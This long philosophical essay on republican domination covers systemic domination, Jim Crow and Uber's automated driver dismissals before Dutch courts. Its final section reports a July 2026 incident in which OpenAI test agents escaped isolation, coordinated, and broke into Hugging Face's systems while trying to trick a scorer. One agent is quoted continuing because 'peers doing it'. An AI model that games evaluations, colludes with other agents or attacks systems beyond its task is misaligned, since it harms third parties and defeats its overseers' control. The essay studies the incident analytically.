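Gädeke also holds that people can be dominated when no individual has power over them, which she calls systemic domination. In the society that excuses rape as flirting, a woman might work at a helpdesk for women, live in a women's community and avoid relationships with men. No man can then interfere with her at will. But advertisements still use women's bodies to sell cars, men in the street still remark on her looks, and she has no more say than before over how other people interpret her refusals.

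On Pettit's view, this woman is only at risk of domination. That seems to leave something out, because she has had to arrange her whole life around the risk. Any man she could live with, however decent, would be in a position to dominate her, and nobody in particular brought this about. Gädeke says she depends on the "accumulated will" of everyone who keeps the norms going. But those millions of people don't share a single will, any more than Jaarte's investors do.

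Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, makes the bolder claim that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. He holds that individuals as such never dominate. Gädeke, by contrast, thinks that individuals can dominate if society gives them the right position, and she denies that a system has any power beyond that of the people acting in it.

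One of Hasan's arguments concerns people who have no master but could be enslaved at any time. Solomon Northup was a free man in the state of New York until kidnappers sold him into slavery in 1841. Before then, he already lived in a country where others could make him a slave, and he could not remove that danger by avoiding any particular person. Hasan concludes that people in this position are already unfree, though they have no dominator in Pettit's sense. His argument resembles the one about the packer between jobs, who will almost certainly have to accept some boss soon, except that these people might never be enslaved.

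Neorepublicans have a good answer to Hasan's argument where there is a state. A government that allows people to sell their neighbours, and gives those neighbours no vote, is itself an agent with uncontrolled power over them. So the state could still have dominated a black man whom nobody owned, because it might have refused to recognise his freedom. Hasan's argument works better for people beyond the reach of any government, in a region where slave traders operate but none has yet heard of their village. Pettit would have to say that they are at risk but not yet unfree.

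A third possibility is to treat the risk itself as a loss of freedom. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, considers members of racial and sexual minorities who live in fear of rogue police officers or harassers. On her reading of republicanism, people are unfree if they are at risk of arbitrary interference. This would count the villagers as unfree even if no institution is their master. But it gives up Pettit's distinction between a power that someone already has and the chance that someone will get it.

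Hasan also has to say what an institution is apart from the people who take part in it. Lovett imagines an island where the law permits slavery. One night the slaveholders realise that slavery is wrong, and they sail away for good. The law still permits slavery, but Lovett says it no longer makes sense to say that the people left behind are dominated, because nobody can interfere with them. Hasan could agree, since a law that nobody upholds is hardly an institution. But then his view implies that an institution needs people to uphold it, and neorepublicans will ask why those people aren't the dominators.

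### Domination that nobody thinks legitimate

Hasan accepts the surprising implication that chattel slavery would have been "mere force" and not domination if nobody had ever regarded slaveholders' power as legitimate. For the same reason, he denies that a mob boss dominates the shopkeepers who pay him for protection.

Blunt had already criticised Richardson and the philosopher James Bohman for tying domination to recognised institutions. He pointed to people who have to work under traffickers' control until they have paid off the debt for being smuggled into another country. The law doesn't recognise this arrangement, but otherwise it can be just like slavery. A theory that counts legal slaves as dominated but excludes these people is based on the wrong feature of slavery.

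Gädeke can deal with many such cases because the norms that matter to her needn't be legal. If a kidnapping lasts for years, she says, we should ask why the neighbours took no notice and why the police failed to respond. The answer may be that few people care what happens to migrants.

But suppose a man keeps a woman in his cellar for eight years while the whole country searches for her. Anyone who found her would free her, and he would go to prison. His power depends entirely on nobody looking in the cellar, so by Gädeke's test it is opportunistic, and he is a violent criminal but not a dominator. Yet the woman can't eat or sleep without his permission, and it is hard to think of anyone more completely subject to another's will. Social recognition makes a dominator's power more secure and harder to escape, but this case suggests it isn't necessary for domination.

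### The source of domination and its site

Blunt's own theory clarifies what these philosophers disagree about. He distinguishes the source of a dominating power from the site where it operates. The source is personal if the power comes from something like a gun or physical strength, and social if it comes from laws or customs. The site is interactional if one agent can interfere at will with another, and systemic if the power lies in rules that fix people's status and that they can't contest.

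The source of domination can be personal or social, and its site can be interactional or systemic, which gives four combinations. A lone gunman's power is personal and interactional, while a slaveholder's is social and interactional. Under an idealised apartheid, where independent judges impartially enforced published rules, the source would be social and the site systemic. No official could treat a black citizen worse than the rules allowed, but black citizens would have had no part in making the rules. Blunt uses this case against Lovett, who argued that public and reliably enforced rules reduce domination.

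Blunt's example of the remaining combination is a gunman with an accomplice. The gunman demands "your money or your life", and the accomplice promises to hit the gunman with a rubber cosh if he takes the money and shoots anyway. The victim can rely on the rule, but the gunman has still imposed it on him. Blunt thinks impartial enforcement can't make up for that, especially when the enforcer is helping with the robbery.

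Pettit allows domination to have a personal or social source, but he always locates it in an agent's power over someone. Gädeke requires a social source but allows domination to be located in either an agent's power or an institution. Hasan also requires a social source, but he thinks only the institution dominates. Blunt accepts every combination of source and location. They judge the main cases as follows.

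| Case | Pettit | Gädeke | Hasan |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mugger robs a walker | The mugger dominates the walker | The mugger does not dominate the walker | The mugger does not dominate the walker |
| An escaped slave robs a slaveholder | The escaped slave dominates for the moment | The escaped slave does not dominate | The escaped slave does not dominate |
| A slaveholder leaves his slave alone | The slaveholder dominates the slave | The slaveholder dominates the slave, who also suffers systemic domination | The institution of slavery dominates the slave |
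| Nobody owns a person, but others could enslave them | The person is at risk, unless an existing agent such as the state already has power over them | The person suffers systemic domination | The institution of slavery dominates the person |

Blunt's account of systemic domination is closer to Pettit's view than it sounds, because Blunt's definition still includes an agent. The dominators are the people who used their power to shape the rules. In his example, a state has an official religion and bars members of other churches from its best universities. An admissions officer who rejects one of them is only following the law. Blunt calls her an "agent of domination", because she helps to maintain the system, but not a "dominating agent", because the decision isn't hers. Pettit could say much the same, and add that the dominating agent is the state.

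### The facilitation view and Jim Crow

The usual neorepublican reply to Gädeke and Hasan is the facilitation view, on which laws and norms only give people the power to dominate. On this view, a law that lets landlords evict tenants at will enables landlords to dominate tenants, but the law itself doesn't dominate them. Neorepublicans accept that such laws matter. As Bryan notes, Lovett and Pettit trace the slaveholder's power to a legal system that grants and protects it.

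Hasan answers that this makes the social side of slavery incidental. If laws and customs are only one way of getting power over people, then a slaveholder and a mugger have the same kind of power and just got it differently. He thinks this misdescribes slavery, because a mugger's victim can go to the police, whereas a slave who ran away had to hide from them.

Neorepublicans can say that the slaveholder's power is far greater than the mugger's, since it covers nearly everything the slave does, for life. Blunt likewise calls the threat of robbery a less intense form of domination, because people can still make and follow plans for their lives. This explains most of the difference Hasan has in mind, but not that a slave's society told him it was his duty to obey. That was a further wrong, but a slave who rejected this duty was no freer than one who believed in it.

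Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South from the late nineteenth century to the 1960s, is a harder case. The encyclopedia entry notes that white southerners didn't need to coordinate on a mass scale to maintain it. They maintained it in their everyday roles as parents, teachers, salesmen or priests, because they thought it was in their interests. A white person who decided to treat black neighbours as equals could do little about how everyone else treated those neighbours.

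But much of Jim Crow was planned. State legislatures passed the segregation laws and kept most black citizens from voting, and a state is a group agent. Sheriffs, landlords and employers also had their own power over black people. Where custom rather than law enforced segregation, as in Lovett and Pettit's café, the white customers can count as a latent team. On the facilitation view, then, black people faced many dominators, and segregation itself need not count as one. The view also explains why one white person's goodwill made little difference, since all the others kept their power.

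The view applies less well to customs that gave nobody a power to interfere. For example, white southerners commonly refused to call black adults "Mr" or "Mrs". This insulted people without removing any option they had, so on Pettit's definition it wasn't domination. For Gädeke, being denied this kind of respect is a large part of what domination is.

The political theorist Melvin Rogers supports her view of what needed to change. He argues that black American writers of the nineteenth century, such as David Walker and Maria W. Stewart, thought legal limits on white power were necessary but not enough. They also wanted white Americans to stop regarding black people as worth less. Neorepublicans can share that aim without agreeing that contempt is itself a loss of freedom, if only because people who respect their neighbours are less likely to join others in throwing them out of a café.

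### Whom to blame and who must act

A slave with a master knows whom to resent, but if an institution dominates him, he may have no complaint against anyone in particular. Pettit thinks there is always a dominator, but the lack of a particular target does not trouble him much. He allows that a complaint of injustice can be addressed to a bystander who could put things right. He also warns against the "moralistic temptation" to look for culprits, because he thinks it can lead people to see the job of politics as censuring wrongdoers rather than rebuilding institutions.

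Gädeke has a similar worry, but she thinks Pettit's own theory encourages the mistake. If muggers are standard examples of dominators, domination looks like a crime that a few people commit, and punishing them looks like the solution. This criticism is unfair to Pettit, whose proposals are mostly about changing laws. But he directs complaints to the state, which is a weakness when the state is one of the dominators, as the southern states were under Jim Crow. Black southerners could appeal to the federal government, but people whose national government upholds the system have no higher body to appeal to.

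Gädeke's later article, *Who Should Fight Domination?* (2021), spreads responsibility for fighting domination more widely. Dominators, dominated people and peripheral agents all share what Gädeke calls political responsibility, because each helps to reproduce the system by occupying a position in it. Each has a duty to acknowledge that position and undermine it. Bystanders who play no part in the system have a more limited duty to support the struggle against it. *Structural Responsibility* reaches a related conclusion, assigning responsibility to the people whom unjust structures have made what they are, because they have the power to transform those structures.

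Gädeke can give victims a share of the responsibility without blaming them, because she separates political responsibility from moral responsibility. This lets her avoid a criticism Pettit makes of Kolodny's theory, which is that if a person becomes someone's inferior partly by submitting, those who submit have themselves to blame. A black mother in Mississippi who taught her son to lower his eyes when white men passed was helping to keep a custom going, but she was also keeping him alive, and it would be absurd to blame her. On Gädeke's view, she could share political responsibility for ending the custom without having done anything wrong.

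When everyone shares a responsibility, knowing who has power over whom helps settle who should act first. A sheriff could refuse to hand a prisoner over to a mob, and a white juror could vote to convict a white murderer. Each would give up a specific power or privilege, and would usually risk less than a black farmer who tried to vote. So even someone who agrees with Hasan that the institution dominates will need something like Pettit's list of dominators to change it.

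### Companies with standing and machines without it

If domination requires a socially recognised position, a company can hold one more easily than a machine acting outside the law. The warehouse firm that employs the packer has a charter and owns property. If it dismisses her and she refuses to leave, the police will remove her, and almost everyone will think the firm was within its rights. Its power is robust in Gädeke's terms, because it doesn't depend on catching her alone or on who its managers are.

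A machine that broke into other people's systems would be more like the mugger. However much damage it could do, its power would last only until someone found a way to stop it. If a company lawfully used a machine to manage its staff, the law would back the machine's decisions, but the standing would belong to the company. Informal norms can also confer standing, so a machine might acquire its own if people came to treat its orders as binding. For example, a village might let a program divide up the water and condemn anyone who took more than it allotted.

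Blunt came close to this subject in 2015 with a thought experiment he called fanciful. A legislator writes the laws of an apartheid state and then dies. Automatons that nobody can reprogram enforce the laws impartially. The favoured group doesn't dominate the other group, because it has no control over the system. The dead legislator can't dominate anyone, and Blunt says the automatons don't either, because they are machines without a will. He tentatively suggests that this could be "pure" systemic domination. If so, the people living under it would be unfree although nobody was keeping them that way. They would still have a complaint against any outsider who could switch the automatons off and chose not to.

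Blunt's automatons could not decide to do anything else. Gädeke mentions a different possibility, an entity such as a deity or an alien so powerful that it needs no one's support. She sets it aside because she thinks of status, and therefore of domination, as a practice between humans. That is reasonable in a theory of racism and sexism. But if a machine seized a city's water supply and could choose who drank, her requirement would imply that it dominated the inhabitants only if enough of them came to accept its authority. Pettit would count it as a dominator from the start, provided it was an agent and knew what it could do, and the example of the woman in the cellar is a reason to think he would be right.

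## Uber's automated dismissals: an algorithm as a firm's instrument

Drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber rarely deal with a supervisor. An app offers them trips, sets their pay and collects passengers' ratings, and if Uber's software flags a driver for possible cheating, the driver may lose access to the app. Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, so it does not fire them in the usual sense, but closing an account has much the same effect. Several drivers who lost their accounts sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and the courts had to decide whether a person or a computer had dismissed them. The answer bears on who, if anyone, dominated the drivers, but does not settle it.

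### Four drivers and a risk team in Krakow

The main case involved four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain data about themselves, supported them, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. Uber had told the drivers that it was closing their accounts for fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, notes that nobody from the company spoke to them in person or heard their side.

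The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by computer if it has legal or similarly serious consequences for them. Uber denied making such decisions. It said that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialist team then investigated and closed an account only if two employees agreed. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making* reports that the court accepted this in March 2021 and found that people had played a meaningful part in the decisions.

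A month later, the same court ordered Uber to restore six other drivers' accounts. That judgment is weak evidence about how the checks worked, because Uber did not appear and lost by default, as Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing* explains.

The four drivers appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for them on 4 April 2023. Uber maintained that its risk team in Krakow had investigated every case by hand. The court found that Uber hadn't shown this work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". It had no example of the team talking to a driver after a first warning and temporary block, and then deciding the case. It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023). Someone in Krakow may well have opened the files, but Uber couldn't prove that this made any difference.

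The drivers won access to the data behind Uber's decisions, so that they could check whether the data were accurate and the decisions lawful. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement from the drivers' union, says that Uber also had to disclose which factors it had considered and roughly how much each had counted. The court rejected Uber's argument that these were trade secrets. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October a court found that Uber had not complied in two drivers' cases and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. Uber continued to say that people had made the decisions. It told TaxiPoint, a trade magazine, that the rulings concerned only a few drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020.

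### The fine of 2026 and the Platform Work Directive

A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch Data Protection Authority took up the case and fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in decisions to block accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, or to close them temporarily or permanently for low ratings.

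Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) reports that the fraud checks looked for drivers who took needless detours to raise the fare or accepted trips without meaning to complete them. Uber says that these blocks were usually brief and that it has never automated the permanent closure of an account. It also says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, and it plans to appeal. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber says it gave up the practices in question years ago.

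A newer law, the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with such decisions more directly by requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers also gain the right to learn about the automated systems that manage them, to have a person review important decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) explains.

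A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, missed it. About ten other countries had only finished consultations or published plans, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and most of them still have to rely on the GDPR and older national laws. The directive would not help the three British claimants in any case, because Britain has left the EU.

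### Whether the software could be the drivers' master

The economist Yanis Varoufakis calls software that manages workers an "algo-boss", a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows. If the Court of Appeal was right that no person had meaningfully decided to dismiss the drivers, perhaps the algo-boss, rather than Uber, dominated them.

Pettit's account of agency is broad enough that the fraud software might qualify as an agent. It registers where a car went, compares the route with a shorter one, and raises a flag if the difference is too large. Pettit's lifeguards, who follow fixed drills, are agents in a similar way. But a lifeguard can ignore the drill, and knows what it means to order someone out of the water. The software cannot ignore its instructions. It raises the same flag whenever it is given the same trips, so it cannot choose to spare a driver, and it does not understand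 that the driver could lose a living. Software that pursued its own goals and could choose how to reach them would be harder to rule out as a possible dominator.

Unlike its software, Uber meets the conditions for being a dominator. It is an agent, as other companies are. It knows that it can close any driver's account, and it could use a different test for fraud or none at all. Closing an account interferes with the driver, even if Uber could claim that it only stops offering trips. Someone who drove yesterday expects to drive tomorrow, and may have leased a car to do it. A similar answer applies to employers who say that dismissal is not interference. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers lost their whole income from one moment to the next. A driver who also works for two rival apps is less exposed to every platform's decisions, whether a person or a program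 makes them.

The reviewers in Krakow are harder to classify. If two of them really decided each case, together they had some power over the driver, though neither could close an account alone. If they only approved what the software had flagged, they were closer to Blunt's admissions officer, who turns people away because the rules require it. Either way, they held their power only as long as Uber gave it to them.

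### How software adds to a firm's power

Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, also conclude that the firm dominates. They define algorithmic domination as being subject to a dominating power whose operations an algorithm directly determines, at least in part. "Directly" means that the algorithm can give people instructions without anyone in between having to interpret the instructions or decide anything. The definition specifies how the power is used but not who holds it. Muldoon and Raekstad think that in gig work the owners and managers hold it, acting together as a group agent.

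They don't say whether something other than an agent could dominate. They count Blunt's automatons, which enforce a dead legislator's laws, as a case of algorithmic domination, but don't settle whether anyone or anything there is a dominator. In workplaces, though, they hold that bosses would still be the dominators even if the software needed no human help, because the bosses chose to install it and choose to keep it running.

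The choice to keep the system running matters more than the choice to install it. Managers can be blamed for having installed it, but domination depends on what someone can do now. Uber's managers dominate drivers because they can still change the software or switch it off. If they could no longer do either, they would be in much the same position as the dead legislator.

Muldoon and Raekstad also argue that software makes this power greater than an ordinary employer's. They divide a manager's power into control over information, control over tasks, and the assessment of workers to reward or punish them, and argue that software extends all three. In one study they cite, Uber showed drivers a passenger's average rating but not the destination, so drivers couldn't tell whether a trip would leave them far from their next fare. Platforms can change the pay for a delivery from minute to minute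 and adjust it to a particular worker's past behaviour. No human manager could reprice every job for thousands of couriers. Workers compare notes in WhatsApp and Facebook groups about how the app seems to behave.

Lowering the pay for a trip counts as interference under the republican definition because it makes an option worse. Withholding the destination is a less obvious case, because silence isn't always misrepresentation. But it does make drivers easier to control, since they can't avoid trips they would have refused had they known the destination.

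Uber could already close any account it liked, but the fraud checks made it easier to find a reason. Before it had such software, somebody would have had to follow a driver's car or read through the trip records to find a suspicious detour. The software checks every trip with almost no effort from Uber. If republicans object to anyone being able to take away another person's options with little effort, then making this easier gives Uber more power over its drivers.

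Muldoon and Raekstad distinguish between the degree of workers' domination and its harshness. Workers who know less and have nobody to talk to are less able to contest decisions, which increases their domination. Removing human managers also makes the treatment harsher, because a supervisor might have excused a courier's lateness and the app won't. The harsher treatment is a real loss to couriers, but not a loss of republican freedom, because a supervisor who can excuse lateness can also refuse to excuse it for a courier he dislikes.

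### Makers, users and the people subject to a system

Uber both builds and uses its software, but often one organisation builds a system and another uses it. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, looks beyond platforms to healthcare, finance, courts and public administration, where organisations may buy systems from other companies. People need these services to exercise their basic liberties. A patient who doesn't get treatment, for example, may be unable to hold a job. Maas describes a power relation between AI systems, "including their developers and deployers", and the people subject to them. That wording allows the system itself to be one of the dominators.

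The doctoral dissertation that followed, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas 2025), describes domination as a relation between two groups of people. It calls those who develop and deploy a system its "shapers" and everyone who has to live with its results the "affected". The shapers dominate the affected for three reasons. They make the important decisions about the system. The system's workings are often opaque, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. And laws and economic arrangements strengthen the shapers while making it harder for others to challenge them. Uber drivers' status as contractors is one such arrangement, because it deprives them of the protection against unfair dismissal that employees often have.

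The word "shapers" covers people who may never have met. Suppose a hospital buys a program that ranks patients for surgery. The developer can change the ranking in every hospital that uses the program, but doesn't know who the patients are. The hospital knows its patients and can overrule the program, but can't see how it works. Unless the two share a plan, they are not a single agent, and each can dominate only through its own power. On Pettit's view, the hospital plainly has such power. The developer is a doubtful case, since Pettit's mugger dominates only the people in the park whom he has noticed. If the hospital comes to depend on the program so much that its doctors can no longer overrule it, more of the power passes to the developer, and a complaint to the hospital will achieve less.

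Opacity complicates this further, because sometimes even the developer can't explain a result. A fraud detector trained on millions of past trips may flag a driver because of a combination of details that no engineer chose or could name. Maas is right that this makes it harder to hold someone accountable, but it doesn't mean the company has less power, since Uber can remove a flag without understanding it. A slaveholder who rolled dice each morning to decide whom to whip couldn't predict his victim, but he would be no less a master, because he could stop using the dice whenever he liked.

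### Replacing a supervisor's discretion

Automation may nevertheless reduce domination. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue for this in *Rule by Automation* (2022), which is mainly about government. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports their three reasons:

- Algorithms have no will or intentions, so they can't be dominating agents.
- Algorithms remove the need for officials to use discretion when they apply laws and policies.
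- Algorithms remove biases that come from a person's mood, hunger or pride.

The fraud software has no will, so it cannot itself be a dominator, but someone may still be using it to dominate, as a person can use a whip.

The argument about discretion is better. The warehouse packer's supervisor could assign her night shifts to settle a grudge. If software assigns the shifts and he can't override it, he loses that power, and she has one fewer dominator, one she met every day. Muldoon and Raekstad tend to overlook this gain when they describe how the app replaces human managers.

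Automating dismissals takes away supervisors' discretion over particular workers, but the firm still decides what rules the software follows, and it can now apply a new rule to everyone at once. Whether workers are freer overall depends on how much power supervisors had over them before and on whether anything limits the firm.

People have good reason to want consistent officials, but taking moods out of decisions does less to reduce domination than it might seem, because predictable power can still be unchecked. Passengers' moods could also still affect Uber's decisions, since its system acted on their ratings. Muldoon and Raekstad quote a driver from an earlier study who felt "at the mercy of random people".

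Sparks and Jayaram limit their view with a condition, which Hamilton illustrates with their example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. The bank's officials must be "under the equal influence of citizens", so that customers can challenge the results and the algorithm doesn't merely carry out its creators' will. Hamilton thinks AI is already a threat to republican freedom, but regards the two positions as compatible because of this condition. Uber's drivers had no such influence over the people who ran the fraud checks, so Uber cannot use their argument as a defence.

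### A published rule that the firm can change

Lovett's view that known and reliably enforced rules keep power from being arbitrary seems more favourable to automation, because software follows rules more reliably than any official. A defender of Uber might say that if the company published its rules, its power over drivers would no longer be arbitrary.

Suppose Uber announced that it would close the account of any driver whose last 100 ratings averaged less than 4.6 stars out of five. A driver has 462 stars from her last 100 ratings, an average of 4.62. A passenger who is annoyed about the traffic gives her one star, which replaces a five from months ago. Her total falls to 458 and her average to 4.58, so she loses her account. The software has applied the rule exactly, without malice or favouritism. The passenger doesn't dominate her, at least on Pettit's view, because he had no idea his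 rating could end her job.

Suppose that Uber has more drivers than it needs and raises the threshold to 4.7. Another driver, whose average has been 4.65 all year, loses his account without having done anything differently. He knew the rule, and the software followed it. But the rule constrained only the drivers, since Uber could change it at any time, perhaps by editing one number. Publishing the rule therefore left Uber with the same power over him as before.

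By Lovett's own standard, publishing a rule isn't enough. If a firm can drop the rule whenever it becomes inconvenient, the rule does not reliably constrain the firm, even if a machine applies it exactly. The fraud checks in the Dutch case failed that standard more simply, because drivers had to go to court to learn what counted against them.

The law could meet Lovett's standard by limiting how Uber changes its rules. It might, for example, require six months' notice and a regulator's approval for any change that would close existing accounts. Drivers could then plan around the threshold, and no manager could use it against them on impulse. For Lovett, this would end much of the domination. Pettit would still object that the drivers had no share in making the rule, and Blunt's example of an impartially enforced apartheid is a reason to take that objection seriously.

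A detector trained on past data raises a further problem for Lovett's view, because it may contain no rule that anyone could publish. Uber could instead commit to a goal, such as catching only fraud, since Lovett allows publicly known goals to constrain power too. But drivers would have to trust that Uber was keeping to that goal unless someone outside the company could test the detector. Even if nobody could explain any single flag, an inspector could run the detector on thousands of trips known to be honest and see how many it flagged, and whether it flagged some groups of drivers more than others.

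### What drivers would need in order to control the decisions

Even a very accurate fraud detector will flag some honest drivers. Suppose it wrongly flags one honest trip in 10,000, and a driver makes 2,000 trips a year. If the errors are independent, the driver has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false accusation each year. So drivers need some way to answer an accusation, and for that they have to know which trip looked suspicious and why, not just that they were flagged for "fraud". A driver who learns that the problem was a detour on a particular evening can show that the road was closed.

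Explaining Uber's decisions to drivers doesn't give them control over those decisions. Maas (2024) imagines a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them. They understand their situation better, but nothing forces him to consider their interests. Similarly, the drivers who won access to their data in 2023 learned more about Uber's decisions but gained no say in them.

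Some of these drivers waited more than two years between losing their accounts and winning on appeal, and few people can go that long without an income. An effective right to contest would also let drivers answer before Uber closed their accounts. When a suspected fraud was serious enough to need an immediate block, Uber could pay drivers for the lost days if the suspicion proved wrong. That would also give Uber a reason to make its detector more accurate.

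The Platform Work Directive's requirement that a human decide will help if it makes firms look properly at each case. But a driver's freedom doesn't depend on having a human decide, because a reviewer whom Uber employs and can overrule is part of the firm's power over the driver. If the team in Krakow had studied every file for a week, Uber would still have been the drivers' master, though a more careful one. A reviewer with real discretion also brings back the moods and favouritism that Sparks and Jayaram wanted to remove. The review becomes a check on Uber's power only if the person who makes the final decision doesn't answer to Uber, such as a judge or an arbitrator whom the company and the drivers' union have chosen together.

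Even an independent arbitrator could not help the driver with 4.65 stars. He objects to the 4.7 threshold itself, and individual appeals only test whether the firm has applied its rules correctly. To gain control, drivers would need some power over the rules, for instance through a union that could block rule changes until it had negotiated over them.

Maas argues that inviting people to help design a system usually doesn't change who holds power, because the developers can ignore what they hear. Participation needs what the 2024 paper calls "teeth", meaning laws that let people force developers and deployers to include them. The penalties under those laws also have to be large enough to affect a large company. Six months after the Court of Appeal's order, Uber still hadn't complied in two drivers' cases, despite the prospect of daily penalties.

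Drivers can share control over Uber's power to close accounts without always getting their way. Passengers have a legitimate interest in not paying for false detours, and most drivers probably want Uber to remove the few who cheat. Pettit holds that each person subject to a power should have an equal share in controlling it. If a driver had helped to negotiate the threshold for closing accounts and had received a fair hearing, he could attribute losing his account to bad luck rather than to Uber's will. Passengers are not subject to that power, so they have a weaker claim to share control of it. But if a union protected fraudulent drivers, legislators would have good reason to limit what it could negotiate.

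Muldoon and Raekstad go further and propose that workers own the platform. CoopCycle, a European federation of bicycle delivery co-operatives, has its own software to match couriers with orders, plan routes and estimate delivery times. The members can decide together what the software should aim for and how long a delivery may take. They can also set up disciplinary procedures that everyone knows, with a right of appeal. A co-operative could even use a fraud detector like Uber's. A courier who thought it too strict could propose a change at the next meeting, and the other members would have a reason to listen because it might flag them too.

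Owning the platform wouldn't remove every pressure on the couriers. If a rival promised delivery in 20 minutes and customers preferred it, the members might have to vote for a pace that none of them liked.

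## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents: whether AI agents held dominating power

Uber's fraud software could raise a flag only when its rules required it. AI agents pursue a task over many steps and work out how to do it themselves, with little supervision, so they are harder to dismiss as a firm's instruments. In July 2026, hundreds of them attacked a company without anyone telling them to.

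OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. It had meant to isolate them from each other, but some found a way to exchange messages, and on 11 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents were in contact and about 700 took part in the attack. It also found that most of them seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test, so that they could trick the scorer.

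### A false belief about the scorer

List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that companies and advanced AI systems raise much the same problem, because both are non-human, goal-directed agents that can greatly affect people's lives. He sees a company as a sort of AI system made of people, since he thinks agency can run on different kinds of hardware, whether biological in animals, electronic in AI systems or social in companies.

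List's conditions for agency are nearly the same as Pettit's: beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them. The agent that set up the main message board seems to meet them. OpenAI had asked it to break into a program by exploiting one particular flaw. After several hours it correctly concluded that this was impossible. It then noticed signs of other agents at work and left a message asking them for ideas. When another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the first agent sent over its notes so that the newcomer could continue the work. Some of its beliefs were mistaken, such as that the others had all thought of messaging independently, when many had copied it, but an agent's beliefs don't have to be true.

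The attack is hard to explain without mentioning a false belief that the agents held. Greenblatt, who took part in METR's inquiry, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that within four hours the agents had a general way of producing the answers that the test asked for. They could have passed by submitting those answers. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had got their answers and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the attack grew out of the agents' days of effort to get around it. Anyone who knew only how the scoring worked would have expected the agents to submit their answers and stop.

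This is the kind of case List has in mind when he says we should believe in whatever our best explanations require. A sceptic could answer that a language model only produces text that fits the patterns in its training data, including its talk of beliefs. METR relied heavily on the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting, which may not always show why they acted. But the agents also acted for days as if the belief were true, and some deliberately ended their own runs to find out more about a check that didn't exist.

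List points out that a company can act only if some of its members act, whereas an AI system, once running, may need no human participation. This matters to republicans because a company's officers can refuse to carry out a decision. Once OpenAI had started the test, the attack on Hugging Face did not depend on any person's cooperation, so no person was in a position to refuse.

### Whether an agent could have stayed out

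Something that can only do one thing has no power to interfere at will. It may seem that an AI agent could never have acted differently, because it runs on a computer, which carries out one fixed operation after another.

List (2024) replies in *Can AI systems have free will?* that what a system can do depends on the level at which we describe it. A description of every circuit in the computer might leave only one possible next step, but a description of just the agent's beliefs and goals would leave several, because many different states of the circuits fit the same beliefs and goals. List thinks the description in terms of beliefs and goals is the relevant one, because it is agents, not circuits, that choose.

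A critic may object that the second description merely omits the facts that determine what the agent will do. But if the state of the brain determines what people do next, the same objection applies to them. Republicans can't require a machine to have more freedom of choice than a slaveholder has, because by that standard slaveholders might not dominate anyone.

On List's account, a program has free will only if it has intentional agency, alternatives to choose from, and causal control, which means that its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. Treating it as a chooser must also explain it better than a simpler account would. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because a mechanical account of it leaves nothing out. The same is true of a chess program that always plays the move with the highest score, and of Uber's fraud detector. List thinks we should treat a system's choices as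 real if it is so complex that nobody can give a useful account of it without mentioning its goals.

Some of OpenAI's agents held back. One came across the attack, described it in its reasoning as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another had the access to restart or delete machines at Hugging Face, but wrote that this raised serious ethical risks and left the machines alone, although it continued with other parts of the attack. A third had planned an experiment that would have helped the others learn about the scorer. It cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting its work because it put the risk to its own result at more than 10 per cent.

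These cases show that such agents could recognise that staying out of the attack was an option, and take it. They don't prove that the agents that joined could have stayed out, since no two agents were in exactly the same position. But the agents that joined often recognised the option too. One of them granted that the attack was outside its task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

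There is also some evidence of causal control. The newcomer with the large budget became one of the agents' main coordinators and sent others to find out whether Hugging Face's systems had any connection to the programs in the test. They found none, and the newcomer seemed to lose interest in the attack. If it lost interest because its belief had changed, then that belief had kept it involved. But METR's record of this agent ends shortly afterwards, so the agent may instead have run out of budget.

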